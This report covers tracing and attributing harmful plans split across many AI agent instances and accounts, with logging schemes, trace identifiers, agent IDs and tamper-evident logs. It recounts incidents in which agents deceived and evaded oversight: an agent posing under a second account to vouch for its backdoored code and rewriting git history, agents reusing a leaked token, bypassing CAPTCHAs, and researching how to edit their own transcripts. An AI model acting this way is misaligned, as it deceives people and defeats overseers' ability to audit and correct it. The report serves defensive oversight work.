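# Linking Distributed Actions Across Many AI Agent Instances and Identities

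## How a harmful plan comes to be split across agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, searching the web or sending messages, with little human direction. A harmful plan can go unnoticed if many copies of an agent, or many accounts, each carry out a small, ordinary-looking part of it. Linking means judging that separate records come from the same source or serve the same plan, and attribution means naming who or what is responsible. Investigators of computer crime faced both problems long before AI agents existed, but one person can now run a large number of agents at once, each of which leaves a separate trail.

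A well-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. The framework broke each attack into technical tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and combined the results from many sessions. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80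 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in sworn testimony on December 17, 2025, that the attackers had set up a network of many accounts, each using separate instances of the model to perform parts of the attacks on different targets (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that parts separated this way often seem benign and form a malicious pattern only when someone puts them together.

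*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as evidence that a monitor which scores one agent's context at a time cannot detect this kind of misuse. According to the paper, Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own account starts earlier, with the sustained nature of the attack triggering detection, and Graham testified that one automated system set off a human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. So one alert was enough to start the investigation, but the full campaign became clear only as people connected the evidence. Anthropic's report does not explain how they linked the accounts, which is what another overseer would most want to copy.

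Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reported in August 2026 that ordinary criminals also split work across sessions.

### Instances, sessions, accounts and principals

An agent instance is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own context (the text the model is working from) and its own start and end. A session is one continuous interaction with an agent, after which the service normally discards the context. For a simple chatbot, an instance and a session are nearly the same. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by a context window and an initial user, and describes it as roughly a chat session.

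An agent may start other instances, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task, so one session can involve many instances. Work can also continue after a session ends. In the espionage campaign, Claude wrote files listing the services it had discovered and the credentials it had harvested, which allowed the operators to resume after an interruption.

An account is the identity under which someone uses a service. One person may hold many accounts, and several agents may share one. Chan and colleagues point out that accounts separate the activity of different users but not the activity of a single user's agent instances. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A campaign is all the actions that serve one plan, whoever carried them out.

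An invented example shows how poorly these units match. An attacker has opened accounts A and B with a model company and stolen the access key to account C, which belongs to a freight firm. The model company's log holds five records. The last two columns of the table give facts that are not in the log.

| Record | Account | Session | Instance | Activity | Principal | Part of the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
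| 1 | A | s1 | i1 | Lists a clinic's public web servers | Attacker | Yes |
| 2 | A | s1 | i2, a sub-agent of i1 | Checks which servers run old software | Attacker | Yes |
| 3 | B | s2 | i3 | Plans a holiday | Attacker | No |
| 4 | C | s3 | i4 | Adds up invoices | Freight firm | No |
| 5 | C | s4 | i5 | Sorts a batch of patient files by date | Attacker | Yes |

Five records make ten pairs, and three of those pairs belong to the campaign: 1 with 2, 1 with 5, and 2 with 5. An overseer who links records whenever the account matches will correctly link 1 with 2, but will also link 4 with 5. That second link is a false link, a wrong judgement that two records belong together, and it brings an innocent freight firm into the case. The same rule misses 1 with 5 and 2 with 5, the pairs that connect the scanning to the patient files. Matching by session avoids the false link but still finds only 1 with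 2. Even an overseer who knew the true principal behind every record would wrongly include the holiday record.

Everything in the example is plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys, which mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. In the same report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of covertly harvesting Claude's answers to train its own models, using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another, where some accounts were also passing along requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In this case, one principal was behind thousands of accounts, and several principals used the same pool.

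### Who divides the work, and what records remain

Sometimes a person splits the plan by opening several sessions or accounts and giving each a piece. The company that hosts the model then has a log of every piece. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a log holds the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call to the model. The log may not contain the plan, which may exist only in the person's head, notes or scripts. The person's own computer can be a better source, since coding assistants leave logs of prompts on the machines that run them. Cisco Talos based its research on such logs, but an overseer seldom has access to that computer.

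A harmful plan may also be split across different companies' models. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator of fake dating apps who used Claude for the conversations and other providers' models for images and suggested replies, so no single provider's log could cover the whole scheme.

An orchestrating agent can also split the work among sub-agents. In another of the 2026 cases, a Chinese-speaking espionage group ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms, in which a lead agent divided the work and sent it to many sub-agents in parallel. This should be easier to trace because the delegation happens in software, so the lead agent's context contains the larger task and the instructions it gave out. But an overseer may not be able to read that context. If the orchestrator runs on the operator's own hardware, the company hosting the sub-agents receives only the narrow instructions.

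Even within one organisation, logs may not link an action to the agent that initiated it. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's delegation, so an investigator cannot trace the action back beyond B. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for each instance, which could tie the activity of sub-agents to the original agent. Chan and colleagues similarly propose linking the identifier of a "descendant" instance to that of its "ancestor".

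In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers chose the targets themselves and spread the work over many accounts, and their automated framework assigned the tasks.

Agents that were meant to be isolated can also begin to cooperate without anyone assigning them roles. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson places two incidents in this category. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the other, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

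The overseer in such a case may have plenty of transcripts, since one organisation ran all the agents and could have kept everything. But the transcripts contain no delegation. The instances are connected through the shared place, where one leaves something and another picks it up, and an overseer who assumes the runs are independent has little reason to look there. Account names can also mislead, because one instance may create a GitHub account and another may use it. *Auditable Agents* makes the general point that when an outcome comes from joint behaviour, no single chain of delegation accounts for it, so the investigator has to recover part of a network of interactions.

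### Levels of attribution

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as establishing which agents' and which principals' actions caused an outcome. Similarly, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that after an incident, investigators have to find out both which system did the harm and on whose authority it acted. An older cybersecurity scheme, in Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the specific perpetrator (often the human at the keyboard), and to the adversary ultimately responsible. In Lin's view, which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker is trying to do.

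For AI agents it is useful to ask five questions:

- Which instance acted? Whoever runs the agent needs this to stop the right process and to read the context that led to the action.
- Which account did it run under? The company hosting the model needs this to warn or suspend someone.
- Which principal was it acting for? Courts and police will want a person or an organisation, and an account name is only a lead.
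- Which company hosts the model? A victim needs this to know whom to ask for help.
- Which plan did the action serve? Without this nobody can tell how many other victims to warn.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because each depends on different evidence, often held by a different party. Chocron and colleagues describe this split between the victim and the model company. The victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, but these do not identify the model company, the session or the account. The model company has the account-linked logs but no efficient way to pick out the responsible session among all those running at the time. Hugging Face, for instance, was already reconstructing the attack on its systems when its investigation and OpenAI's connected, and nobody knew whose agents they were until then. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cautions that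 a network address may not reliably identify an agent instance.

Investigators cannot identify the principal from the account if someone has stolen the account's key. The log correctly records that the account made the request, but the account's owner had nothing to do with it. Investigators also cannot identify the plan from a single instance if that sub-agent received only a fragment of it. In the espionage campaign, a complete transcript of one task could still give no hint of the campaign's purpose.

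Finding the plan also does not identify the principal. Anthropic needed evidence beyond the content of the tasks to name the campaign's sponsor. Graham's testimony lists technical evidence from the infrastructure the attackers used to hide their access, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Anthropic stated its conclusion with "high confidence". That seems fair because several independent signs agree, although a careful impostor could imitate the working hours and probably the choice of targets.

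When isolated agents have begun to cooperate, investigators may know the principal from the start, but that may not explain where the plan came from. The organisation that ran the test is responsible for its agents, but it did not order what they did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* goes further, arguing that some outcomes have no single point of failure because a group of agents can behave in ways that none of them does alone. An investigator who looks for a single guilty instance may then blame whichever one took the last step.

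Several older fields supply methods for this work. Record linkage uses statistics to decide whether two records without a common identifier refer to the same entity, and it can combine many weak resemblances between sessions. Research on Sybil identities, the many identities that one party secretly controls, offers ways to find accounts that share a hidden owner and to make new accounts harder to create. Provenance standards specify how to record which data each action used and produced, and on whose behalf. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) uses such records to trace a harm back to the components that contributed to it and the parties behind them. Taint analysis labels a piece of data and carries the label to anything a program computes from it, so that an overseer can recognise in one session what an agent took in another.

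## What to log, and which identifiers to attach to each action

An overseer cannot record an agent's actions after the fact, so linking them depends heavily on what someone decided to log before anything went wrong. Anthropic, for example, has run two searches that were possible only because it had stored transcripts. In July 2026 it searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in one case as early as April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, none of the three had noticed. In the later search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. This search found the four incidents known by then and nothing else as severe.

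### The fields of a log record

Each record should cover one action: a call to the model, a call to a tool, a message to another agent, or the start of a sub-agent. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and passes its commands to tools, should fill in every field, because an agent can misreport its own identity by mistake or on purpose.

| Field | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
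|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Which running copy acted? | Two copies working under one account look like one |
| Parent instance | Which agent started this one? | A sub-agent's narrow task has no visible purpose |
| Trace identifier | Which original request led to this action? | Investigators must piece the request together from times and content |
| Account | Under which identity did the agent use the service? | The host does not know whom to warn or suspend |
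| Principal | For whom was the agent acting, and how does the operator know? | Responsibility stops at an account name |
| Credential used | Which key or token gave access? | Use of a stolen key looks like ordinary use |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and with which safeguards on? | Nobody can tell which other deployments share the fault |
| Tool call, with inputs and outputs | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Only the agent's own description of its work remains |
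| Time of each action | In what order did things happen? | Investigators cannot tell cause from effect |
| Hashes of files read and written | Exactly which content did the agent handle? | A handover through a shared file leaves no link |
| Instructions, limits and approvals | What had someone allowed? | Authorised and unauthorised actions look the same |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change, even to one letter, almost certainly gives a different one. If instance 4 writes a file and instance 9 later reads a file with the same hash, the two handled identical content, even if someone renamed the file in between.

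Hashes are also the right way to log credentials. If the log held the keys themselves, anyone who stole it could use them. With hashes, an investigator can still see that two actions used the same key.

The harness should give each instance a long random identifier when it starts and never reuse that identifier for another instance. It should also record the instance's parent at that time, because the connection is hard to recover later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. For instance, an agent can start a copy of itself by calling a model company's API as any customer would, and the harness then detects only an outgoing web request.

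Along with the principal's name, the log should record how the operator learned it. If the name came from the access key alone, as it would for the freight firm in the invented example, an investigator will know not to rely on the name.

For each tool call, the log should hold the exact command and the exact reply. It should also keep any reasoning the model produced, marked as complete or summarised, because that affects how far it can be relied on. In Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of three incidents from the summer of 2026, Anthropic had full reasoning traces and found them highly informative, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had only summaries from the model providers and cautioned that these might be less faithful. Long-running agents also periodically shorten their own context by having a model summarise it. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes how such a summary can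 turn a suspicion that a target is a real person into a false certainty that the target is part of a simulation. The harness should save the context from before and after each summary, because the summary alone would not show when the doubt disappeared.

Clocks on different machines disagree, sometimes by more than the time between two actions. A counter for each instance, which goes up by one with every action, preserves the order within that instance even when the clocks are wrong. It also reveals missing records, such as when the log goes from action 211 to action 213.

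Lowenstein Sandler recommends a rehearsal that takes one important agent workflow and tests whether the records alone show which instructions the agent had, which credentials and tools it used, whom it contacted, and which actions needed approval. The firm also asks which records someone could edit, and which would still exist 90 days later.

### How a trace identifier travels, and where it stops

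A trace identifier is a number copied into every record that arises from the same original request. Software engineers invented tracing to find out why a web page was slow when dozens of programs helped produce it. Programs usually pass the number along using W3C Trace Context, a web standard since 2020. It defines a header, a line of text that travels with a web request, containing a version number, the trace identifier, an identifier for the caller's own step (called a span), and a flag for whether the caller is keeping a record.

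Suppose a user asks a lead agent for a market report, the lead agent starts a sub-agent to gather prices, and the sub-agent calls a search tool. With the identifiers shortened, the records look like this:

| Step | Trace identifier | This span | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent receives the request | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Sub-agent starts work | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| Search tool runs | 7c1e | c3 | b2 |

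The harness creates the identifier 7c1e when the request arrives. When it starts the sub-agent, it passes along 7c1e and the span a1, and the sub-agent's record gets a new span, b2, with a1 as its parent. The call to the search tool includes 7c1e and b2 in its header. An investigator who starts from a suspicious search can retrieve every record marked 7c1e and follow the parent spans back to the user's request. The model does not need to see these identifiers, and hiding them is safer because the model might copy them wrongly or misuse them.

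OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for AI agents built on the same scheme. They give separate names to creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, and include fields for the agent, the conversation, the model and the tool call. Two common settings are wrong for an overseer. First, the conventions make the content of messages and tool calls optional because it may be sensitive, so a standard installation can record that an agent ran a command without recording the command itself. Second, many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for finding slow pages but can miss most of an attack. If an attacker split a plan into 50 requests, each with its own trace, and the system kept one trace in ten, it would keep only about five of the requests.

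Even with the right settings, the trail stops in several places.

Another company's service may ignore the header or start a new trace, and the W3C standard permits this. The service also controls any records it keeps. The harness should therefore also log any request number the service returns, so that the two companies have a shared identifier for matching records if they later cooperate.

A shared file has no request header to carry a trace ID. If one agent saves a list of passwords and an agent working on a different request opens it, the log holds two traces with no link between them. The file's hash can connect them if nobody changed the file in between.

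A new session usually means a new trace. In the example from the previous section, the scan of the clinic's servers and the sub-agent's check for old software would share a trace identifier, but the sorting of patient files, which happened in another session under a stolen key, would not. OpenTelemetry lets software link one trace to another. This works when the harness has a record of the connection, as when it resumes a saved job, but not when a person copies notes from one window to another.

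A company that hosts models also can't rely on trace identifiers supplied by customers, because a customer who runs an orchestrator on private hardware can send a new identifier with every request or copy somebody else's. The company should create its own identifiers and store the customer's in a separate field, as an unverified claim.

### What a shared credential does to attribution

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Agents coordinated through the code-hosting site GitHub, where one left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files.

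Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the institute's longer report, gives the technical details. An agent running Mythos 5 exposed a GitHub access token on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account, and began using a shared repository as a message board. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the token, used the inherited account, signed up with outside network services, and exposed a malicious server from its test machine. It is unclear why the first agent exposed the token. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it did so deliberately, for other agents to reuse, while NeuralTrust describes the leak as part of the agent's own operations.

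An access token works for whoever presents it. Before the leak, an action under this account pointed to a single agent. Afterwards, it could have come from the agent that opened the account, another copy of Mythos 5, a different company's model, or any stranger who had read the public page. GitHub suspended the account, but it could no longer tell from the account name who had done what. Network addresses might have narrowed down the source, though all the test agents worked from the same institute and at least one used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

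AISI could do better because it had a transcript for each run. Its staff went through all 122 transcripts (212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs) using automated screening followed by manual review. They attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The exercise also produced the reverse case, one agent using more than one account. A Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the project's maintainer refused the code anyway. Anyone reading the page would see two accounts that agreed, but the operator's log would show the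 same instance identifier for both, as long as the harness recorded which instance opened and used each account.

An operator should give each instance its own credential, set to expire soon after the task ends. The log should record every account an agent opens and every credential it picks up, as well as the credentials the operator issued. The operator should also log outgoing network connections separately from the transcripts. AISI first learned of the incident on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor. AISI (2026) has since reported extensive work on its sandboxing and monitoring.

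### Agent IDs

The identifiers described so far work inside one organisation. A bank or website that deals with somebody else's agent sees none of them. It may see an access token, but tokens usually identify a user or device and do not carry over between services. The request may also name an AI system, but anyone can type that name.

Chan and colleagues propose letting each instance show outsiders its identifier along with attributes, which are other useful information such as the name of the company running the agent, past incidents or safety test results. An attribute can apply to one instance, to everything a user runs, or to every copy of a model. The service that receives the ID can store it with its own record of the transaction, giving an investigator a string that appears in the logs of both the service and the company running the agent.

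The service has to know that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues set out four conditions: the ID arrived unaltered, the claimed author issued it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and the service trusts the author. Encryption in transit, which websites already use, protects against alteration, and a digital signature proves who issued the ID. The third condition is harder to meet, because an attacker can copy a genuine ID and present it with a different agent. The proposed answer is to bind the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard binds a statement of origin to an image. No technique can guarantee the fourth condition, because a dishonest company can put valid signatures on false IDs.

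### Credentials that name both the agent and the person

An ID identifies the agent, but a service also needs to know who gave the agent authority. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls linking the two identity binding and splits it into two steps: checking a person's or company's identity, and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares the result to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver through a registry.

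OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account, can already produce a credential with both names. Its token exchange extension dates from 2020. For a user called Dana and agent instance 12, it could work as follows:

1. Dana signs in and agrees that the agent may read a calendar but not change it.
2. The harness sends an authorisation server Dana's token and a separate credential for instance 12.
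3. The server checks both and issues a signed token that names Dana as the subject and instance 12 as the actor. The token lists the permission and expires in ten minutes.
4. The calendar service checks the signature, the permission and the expiry time, and writes both names in its log.

If instance 12 passes the job to instance 13, a new token can name 13 as the current actor and list 12 as the previous one. The standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow access, but investigators can use the list to trace the chain of delegation.

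A token like this still works for anyone who copies it. Had the leaked GitHub token named an instance, every later user would have appeared in the log as that instance with no sign of error, which is worse than having no name in the log. Another OAuth extension, DPoP, ties a token to a private key. The caller must sign each request with the key, so a copied token is useless without it. The harness should hold the key where the agent cannot read it, or the agent could leak both.

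Delegated credentials also cover only the access an operator grants. The Mythos 5 agent signed up for a GitHub account itself, so no delegated credential covered that account.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes a version that needs no central issuer. An agent's identifier derives from a public key, and a signed authorisation with a time limit ties its actions to a human principal. The design adds a hash of the model and a check on its behaviour, to catch someone who swaps in a different model under the same identity. SPIFFE, an existing system for identifying cloud software, establishes which machine or container is running but not which model. The proposed design does not cover stolen employee credentials, so a thief with Dana's login could still authorise an agent in Dana's name.

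### Objections and the state of standards

Theft is the most practical objection to all of these schemes. Short expiry times and private keys make a stolen credential less useful, but a thief who controls the whole machine can use it until it expires. Signatures make forgery easier to resist. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that an attacker can strip identity information from the data attached to an output, and may be able to remove a watermark too. But stripping leaves the agent with no ID, and a service can treat it differently from an agent with a valid one.

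Linking an agent to a person does not require publishing that person's identity, which matters because critics can also object that IDs would let companies follow people everywhere. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the ID could confirm that a real person is responsible without giving the name. Chan and colleagues would reserve user identification for high-stakes settings, such as agents that work with critical infrastructure. They concede that it is hard to stop someone who has received a person's identity from passing it on.

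The hardest objection is that a malicious user has no reason to adopt an ID. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware can leave it out. Chan and colleagues answer that services can make IDs worth having. A payment service could limit how many transactions an agent without an ID may make, and a website could let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to block bots. Agents without IDs could still use the services. They cite HTTPS, the secure web protocol, as a precedent, because it became normal without central enforcement after browser and search engine companies pushed for it.

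The HTTPS precedent is more encouraging about adoption than about crime, since fraudulent websites now use HTTPS too. The incentive to use an ID is also weak if agents can get through without one. The Hacker News reports that in AISI's exercise, the agent behind the malicious code failed GitHub's CAPTCHA when registering through Tor, then switched to another route where no puzzle appeared. iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat four CAPTCHA challenges while signing up with network providers. IDs will probably most help honest operators whose agents go wrong or whose credentials are stolen. AISI's own incident shows that those cases matter.

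Standards are at different stages. Trace Context and OAuth token exchange are finished, though neither was designed with AI agents in mind. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions were still labelled "development" in early 2026, so field names could change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In the same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could be used to identify agents, authorise them and audit their actions. The centre asked for comments and set no requirements. In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues still saw no single framework that could distinguish humans from agents, tie an agent's identity to the model actually running, and bind its actions to a responsible person. They were promoting their own framework,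 but the gap they describe is consistent with the other work.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log is weak evidence if the agent under investigation could have changed it. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. It works like this:

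1. The harness sends each record to a separate log server as the action happens. Its credential allows it to add records but not to change or delete them, and the agent has no access to the server at all.
2. The server adds the hash of the previous entry to the new one.
3. The server computes a hash of the whole new entry, including the previous hash.
4. Every minute or so, the server sends the latest hash to someone independent, such as an auditor.
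5. To check the log, anyone can recompute the hashes from the beginning and compare the result with the auditor's copies.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds all the numbers in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
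| Instance 12 reads file 40 | 0 | 0 × 7 + 12 + 40 = 52 | 52 |
| Instance 12 sends file 40 to server 9 | 52 | 52 × 7 + 12 + 40 + 9 = 425 | 25 |
| Instance 15 deletes file 40 | 25 | 25 × 7 + 15 + 40 = 230 | 30 |

The auditor holds the final hash, 30. Suppose someone changes the middle entry to say that the agent sent file 41. Its hash becomes 26, which no longer matches the 25 in the next entry. Deleting the middle entry also causes a mismatch, because the last entry contains 25 and the entry now before it has the hash 52.

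A careful intruder would recompute every hash after the change. The last hash would then be 37, and only a comparison with the auditor's copy, 30, would reveal the change. The auditor's copy is also the only protection against someone deleting the last entry, since the first two still form a valid chain. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, because anyone could find a false entry with the right toy hash in seconds.

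The Mythos 5 case shows why the outside copy matters. Git, the system that stores code on GitHub, is a hash chain because each saved change includes the hash of the one before. After the bystander's warning, the agent rewrote the history of its branch and uploaded the new version over the old one. The new chain was internally consistent, so only people or systems that still had the old hashes could tell that it was not the original. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that organisations should ask whether agents need to be able to change systems that may later serve as evidence, and should keep independent logs where they do.

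A hash chain can show that nobody has altered an entry since the auditor received a hash covering it, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If an agent acts through a channel that the harness does not watch, there is no entry to protect. If a tool returns a false result, or an agent fakes a tool call before the record leaves the machine, the log preserves the false record. An intruder who controls the log server can also rewrite anything added since the auditor last received a hash, so sending hashes more often reduces how much they can rewrite.

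### What full logging costs

Plain text is cheap to store. The estimate below is for 1,000 agents that each complete one long run a day. It assumes about 1,745 messages per run, the average in AISI's exercise (212,840 messages over 122 runs). Those runs were demanding cybersecurity tasks, so many office agents would probably produce fewer messages.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 1,000 | Assumption |
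| Messages per run | 1,745 | AISI's exercise |
| Size of a message with its log fields | 5 kilobytes | Assumption, roughly 800 words of text |
| New data per day | 8.7 gigabytes | 1,000 × 1,745 × 5 kilobytes |
| New data per year | 3.2 terabytes | 365 days |
| Storage price | $0.023 per gigabyte per month | Assumed price for standard cloud storage |
| Cost of holding a full year of logs | About $73 a month | 3,185 gigabytes × $0.023 |

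A second copy in a separate place would double the bill to about $146 a month. Making the logs quickly searchable costs more than keeping them. At an assumed 50 cents per gigabyte, loading a year's logs into a search system would add about $1,600. Assuming the same message size, everything AISI's investigators had to read would come to about one gigabyte.

Saving screenshots is one of two choices that can make the cost far higher. If every message included an image and took 500 kilobytes, storage would cost about $7,300 a month.

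A log can also save the complete input to every model call. An agent normally sends the model its whole history each time, so the log repeats the early messages many times. With 1,745 messages and a model call for every second one, each run would log about 760,000 copies of messages, and storing a year of logs would cost about $32,000 a month. These figures are upper limits, because agents shorten their context as they run. The harness can avoid nearly all of this storage by saving each message once and listing, for each call, the hashes of the messages in its input. An investigator can then rebuild the exact input to any call.

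Deleting logs early saves little money. On the original assumptions, keeping them for 90 days instead of a year would cut the bill from $73 a month to about $18. Anthropic found its April intrusion in late July, when a 90-day limit might already have deleted the records of it.

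## Recording which action led to which

Even with a complete log, an investigator must still work out which actions made others possible. A trace identifier connects the records of one request, but the parts of a split plan usually belong to different requests and are connected only by the data they share. A provenance graph records those connections as a network showing which actions used and produced which data, and for whom.

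### The PROV model

The usual vocabulary for such graphs comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a web page. Two versions of a file can be two entities.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A tool call is an activity, and so is one run of a script.
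- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, companies and running software all qualify, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

Five relations do most of the work.

| Relation | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| used | Activity | Entity | A run used a script |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity | Activity | A report wasGeneratedBy a run |
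| wasDerivedFrom | Entity | Entity | A translation wasDerivedFrom the original text |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity | Agent | A run wasAssociatedWith instance 12 |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent | Agent | Instance 12 actedOnBehalfOf Dana |

The first three point from the later thing to the earlier one, so following them leads back towards the cause. The last one can form a chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to a sub-agent that acts for an orchestrator, which acts for a person. Under the standard, whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the result.

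### Three agents and a stolen database

In this invented example, agent A writes a file, agent B reads it in a later session and produces a script, and agent C runs the script under another account. Agent D does unrelated maintenance.

| Activity | Day | Agent | On behalf of | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Monday | A | Holder of account 1 | Nothing recorded | servers.txt, a list of outdated servers |
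| Coding | Tuesday | B | Holder of account 1 | servers.txt, style.txt | copy.sh, a script |
| Run | Wednesday | C | Holder of account 2 | copy.sh, customer database | customers.zip |
| Maintenance | Wednesday | D | Holder of account 1 | servers.txt | repairs.txt |

The harm is customers.zip, an archive of stolen data. Tracing back from it takes five steps:

1. The run generated customers.zip. It leads to agent C and account 2.
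2. The run used the customer database and copy.sh.
3. The coding activity generated copy.sh. It leads to agent B and account 1.
4. The coding activity used servers.txt and style.txt.
5. The scan generated servers.txt. It leads to agent A.

The two accounts share no session or trace identifier, and only copy.sh connects them. Matching hashes in the two logs would confirm the link, but if someone edited the script in between, tracing stops at step 2.

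Tracing forward from servers.txt gives a different set of records. Two activities used the file. One path leads through the coding and the script to the stolen archive, and the other ends harmlessly at repairs.txt. Forward tracing is how to find further victims. If another agent had run copy.sh against a second company, a trace forward from copy.sh would have found that run, but a trace back from customers.zip would have missed it. However, a forward trace also includes everyone who used the file, including agent D.

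A harness can record "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" automatically, but "wasDerivedFrom" requires judgement. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Agent B's style.txt may likewise have had no influence on the agent's output. The standard requires some influence for a derivation but does not specify how to establish it.

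### Tracing backward through an operating system

Security investigators traced attacks this way long before AI agents. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan introduced BackTracker, a tool that logs when programs start other programs, read and write files, and receive data from the network. An investigator picks a starting point, such as a file that should not exist. BackTracker then reads the log backward from the latest event, keeping a list of suspect objects, each with a cut-off time. It adds an event to the graph only if the event affected a listed object before that object's cut-off. It then adds the event's source to the list, with the event's time as the source's cut-off.

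In the example, if agent A had added a server to servers.txt on Thursday, BackTracker's cut-offs would have excluded the change because it came too late to affect the script.

King and Chen tried the tool on a computer they had left open to attack. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects, and filters then reduced it to 24, few enough to see that the intruder had come in through the web server. Some of the filters removed files that nearly every login session touches, which can also remove a real link.

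A later version also traced forward. Its developers described an intruder who logs in as a privileged user and schedules a slow network scan for that night. Neither the login nor the scan is suspicious enough to raise an alarm, but the graph links them through the file used to schedule the scan.

### Dependency explosion

A log of this kind records that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not which reads affected the write. To avoid missing a real dependency, a tool has to treat every earlier read as a cause. After a program has run for a few days, everything it writes appears to depend on everything it has read. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

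Lee, Zhang and Xu worked through a typical case in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. Over 29 minutes, a user with an email program and the Firefox browser open visited 11 websites, viewed 14 emails, and clicked a link in one of the emails that installed a back door. A trace from the back door led to Firefox and then to 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. An investigator who picked the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source.

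The standard remedy is to divide a program's run into smaller units, so that an output depends only on the inputs to its own unit. Lee and colleagues observed that long-running programs, including all 94 Linux programs they examined, mostly repeat a loop that handles one click, request or message at a time. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a unit and also records when one unit leaves work for another. In the phishing case, it cut the graph from 354 links to 23 and led to the right email. It slowed programs by less than 1.4 percent.

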